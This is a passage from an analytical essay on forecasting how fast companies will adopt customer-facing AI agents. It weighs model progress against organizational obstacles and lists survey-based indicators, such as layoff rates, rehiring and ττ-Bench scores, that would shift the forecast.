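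The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much faster progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published three days after the article by Kapoor and colleagues, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel had previously thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and revised that estimate largely because of AI's rapid advances in mathematics.

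This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. It conflicts with a forecast of how fast firms will use AI only if very capable AI can do the organizational work itself, such as connecting old databases, writing down unwritten rules and redesigning jobs. If it can, better models would raise r as well as bring t0 forward. The table shows which obstacles better models would probably remove.

| Obstacle to customer-facing agents | Parameter | Effect of better models |
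|---|---|---|
| Too many mistakes for unchecked work | t0 | Largely removes it |
| Requests that need judgement or several systems | K | Raises the ceiling gradually |
| Poor data and old software | r | Helps with the technical work, but managers still have to grant access and settle which records are right |
| Customers who doubt that agents can help | r | Removes the cause, but customers need time to notice |
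| Customers who want a person anyway | K | Little |
| Legal right to a person | K | None on the law, though fewer customers may use it |
| Spare staff for disruptions | K, for staff savings | Partial, since agents would resolve more of the extra contacts |
| Liability for wrong answers | t0 | Fewer claims, but the same legal duty |

Models cannot yet do the organizational work reliably. In the *ττ-Bench* test, the agents that models built did far worse than those that experts designed, partly because the models rarely asked about unwritten rules, the knowledge that organizations find hardest to pass on.

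Supporters of the slower forecast often cite the history of electricity. Johnston and colleagues recall the economist Paul David's account of factories that replaced their central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept everything else the same. Large gains came only when factories gave machines their own small motors and rearranged the floor, which took decades. A company that puts an agent in front of an unchanged support department is like the factories that replaced only the engine. The company can answer questions about late parcels more cheaply, but the agent cannot tell the warehouse why the parcels are late.

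Factories, however, had to rebuild floors and scrap machinery, whereas firms can try a new way of working with software at much lower cost. Johnston and colleagues think this could make agents spread faster than earlier technologies. The jump from 20% to 75% in a month shows that organizational change can be quick when managers want it and staff already trust the tools. The evidence so far supports Kapoor and colleagues' account of what sets the pace outside the AI companies, but it does not show that the pace must remain slow.

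We can infer little about K from either view. A superintelligent agent would still have to transfer a Spanish customer who asked for a person. A company could make the agent so good that few customers asked, but that would take much longer to show up in the figures than releasing a new model does.

### Signs that would change a forecast

The table lists measures that firms and pollsters already publish, with the results that should make a forecaster expect faster or slower diffusion. The thresholds are judgements, chosen to be larger than normal survey error where possible.

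| Measure | Latest figure | Sign of faster diffusion | Sign of slower diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service leaders who have cut staff because of AI (Gibson) | 21% | 30% or more by spring 2027 | Still about 20% |
| Service leaders who have rehired after cuts (Gibson) | 7% | Below 10% in early 2028 | 18% or more |
| AI-assisted resolutions that AI completes alone (Salesforce) | 40% | Above 60% next year | Flat |
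| Customers who used a company chatbot in their latest contact (Gartner) | 7% | Above 15% | Flat |
| Fin's price per resolution (My AskAI) | $0.99 | Falls | Rises towards $3 |
| Agents built by AI models on *ττ-Bench* (Shi and colleagues) | 23.9% | Close to the experts' 82.2% | Flat despite better models |

The first test comes soonest. In autumn 2025, 31% of leaders told Gartner that they had made AI-related layoffs or planned to by the end of March 2027. For that many to have made them by then, the share would have to rise about ten times as fast as it did between the last two surveys. McKinsey's respondents predicted more cuts in service operations than they later reported, so forecasters should discount such plans. In the Gartner survey, 80% of leaders felt pressure to change their workforce because of AI, and some may have announced plans to satisfy their bosses.

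If rehiring rises along with AI-related job cuts, firms are probably experimenting more and making more mistakes, which is compatible with fast diffusion. If rehiring rises while new cuts stop, agents have probably reached their limit for now.

New laws could limit staff savings even if agents kept improving. If other European countries copied Spain's right to speak to a person, or Congress passed the Keep Call Centers in America bill, forecasts of staff savings should fall, but forecasts of adoption would hardly need to change.

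Customer-facing agents could spread further if customers use agents of their own. Gartner's *Customer Service Leaders Should Strategically Integrate Agentic AI to Enhance Efficiency* (2025) predicts that AI systems acting for customers will start half of all service requests by 2030. Customers who refuse to talk to a company's agent may not mind having their own software do it. But Gartner also expects total requests to increase, so company agents could resolve a much larger share of them without saving staff much time.

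The companies that started earliest offer the best evidence about K, because they have already done most of the integration work. If Airbnb's share of issues resolved without staff levels off near 50% while its agent keeps improving, that would suggest a low ceiling. At Air India, about half of customers still choose a person first, nearly three years after the airline launched its assistant. If that half does not shrink, better answers can raise the assistant's share of all contacts only slightly. Late starters are more informative about r. If a firm launches an agent in 2027 and reaches Airbnb's current share within months, that would suggest the early companies progressed slowly because they had to learn things that later ones can skip.
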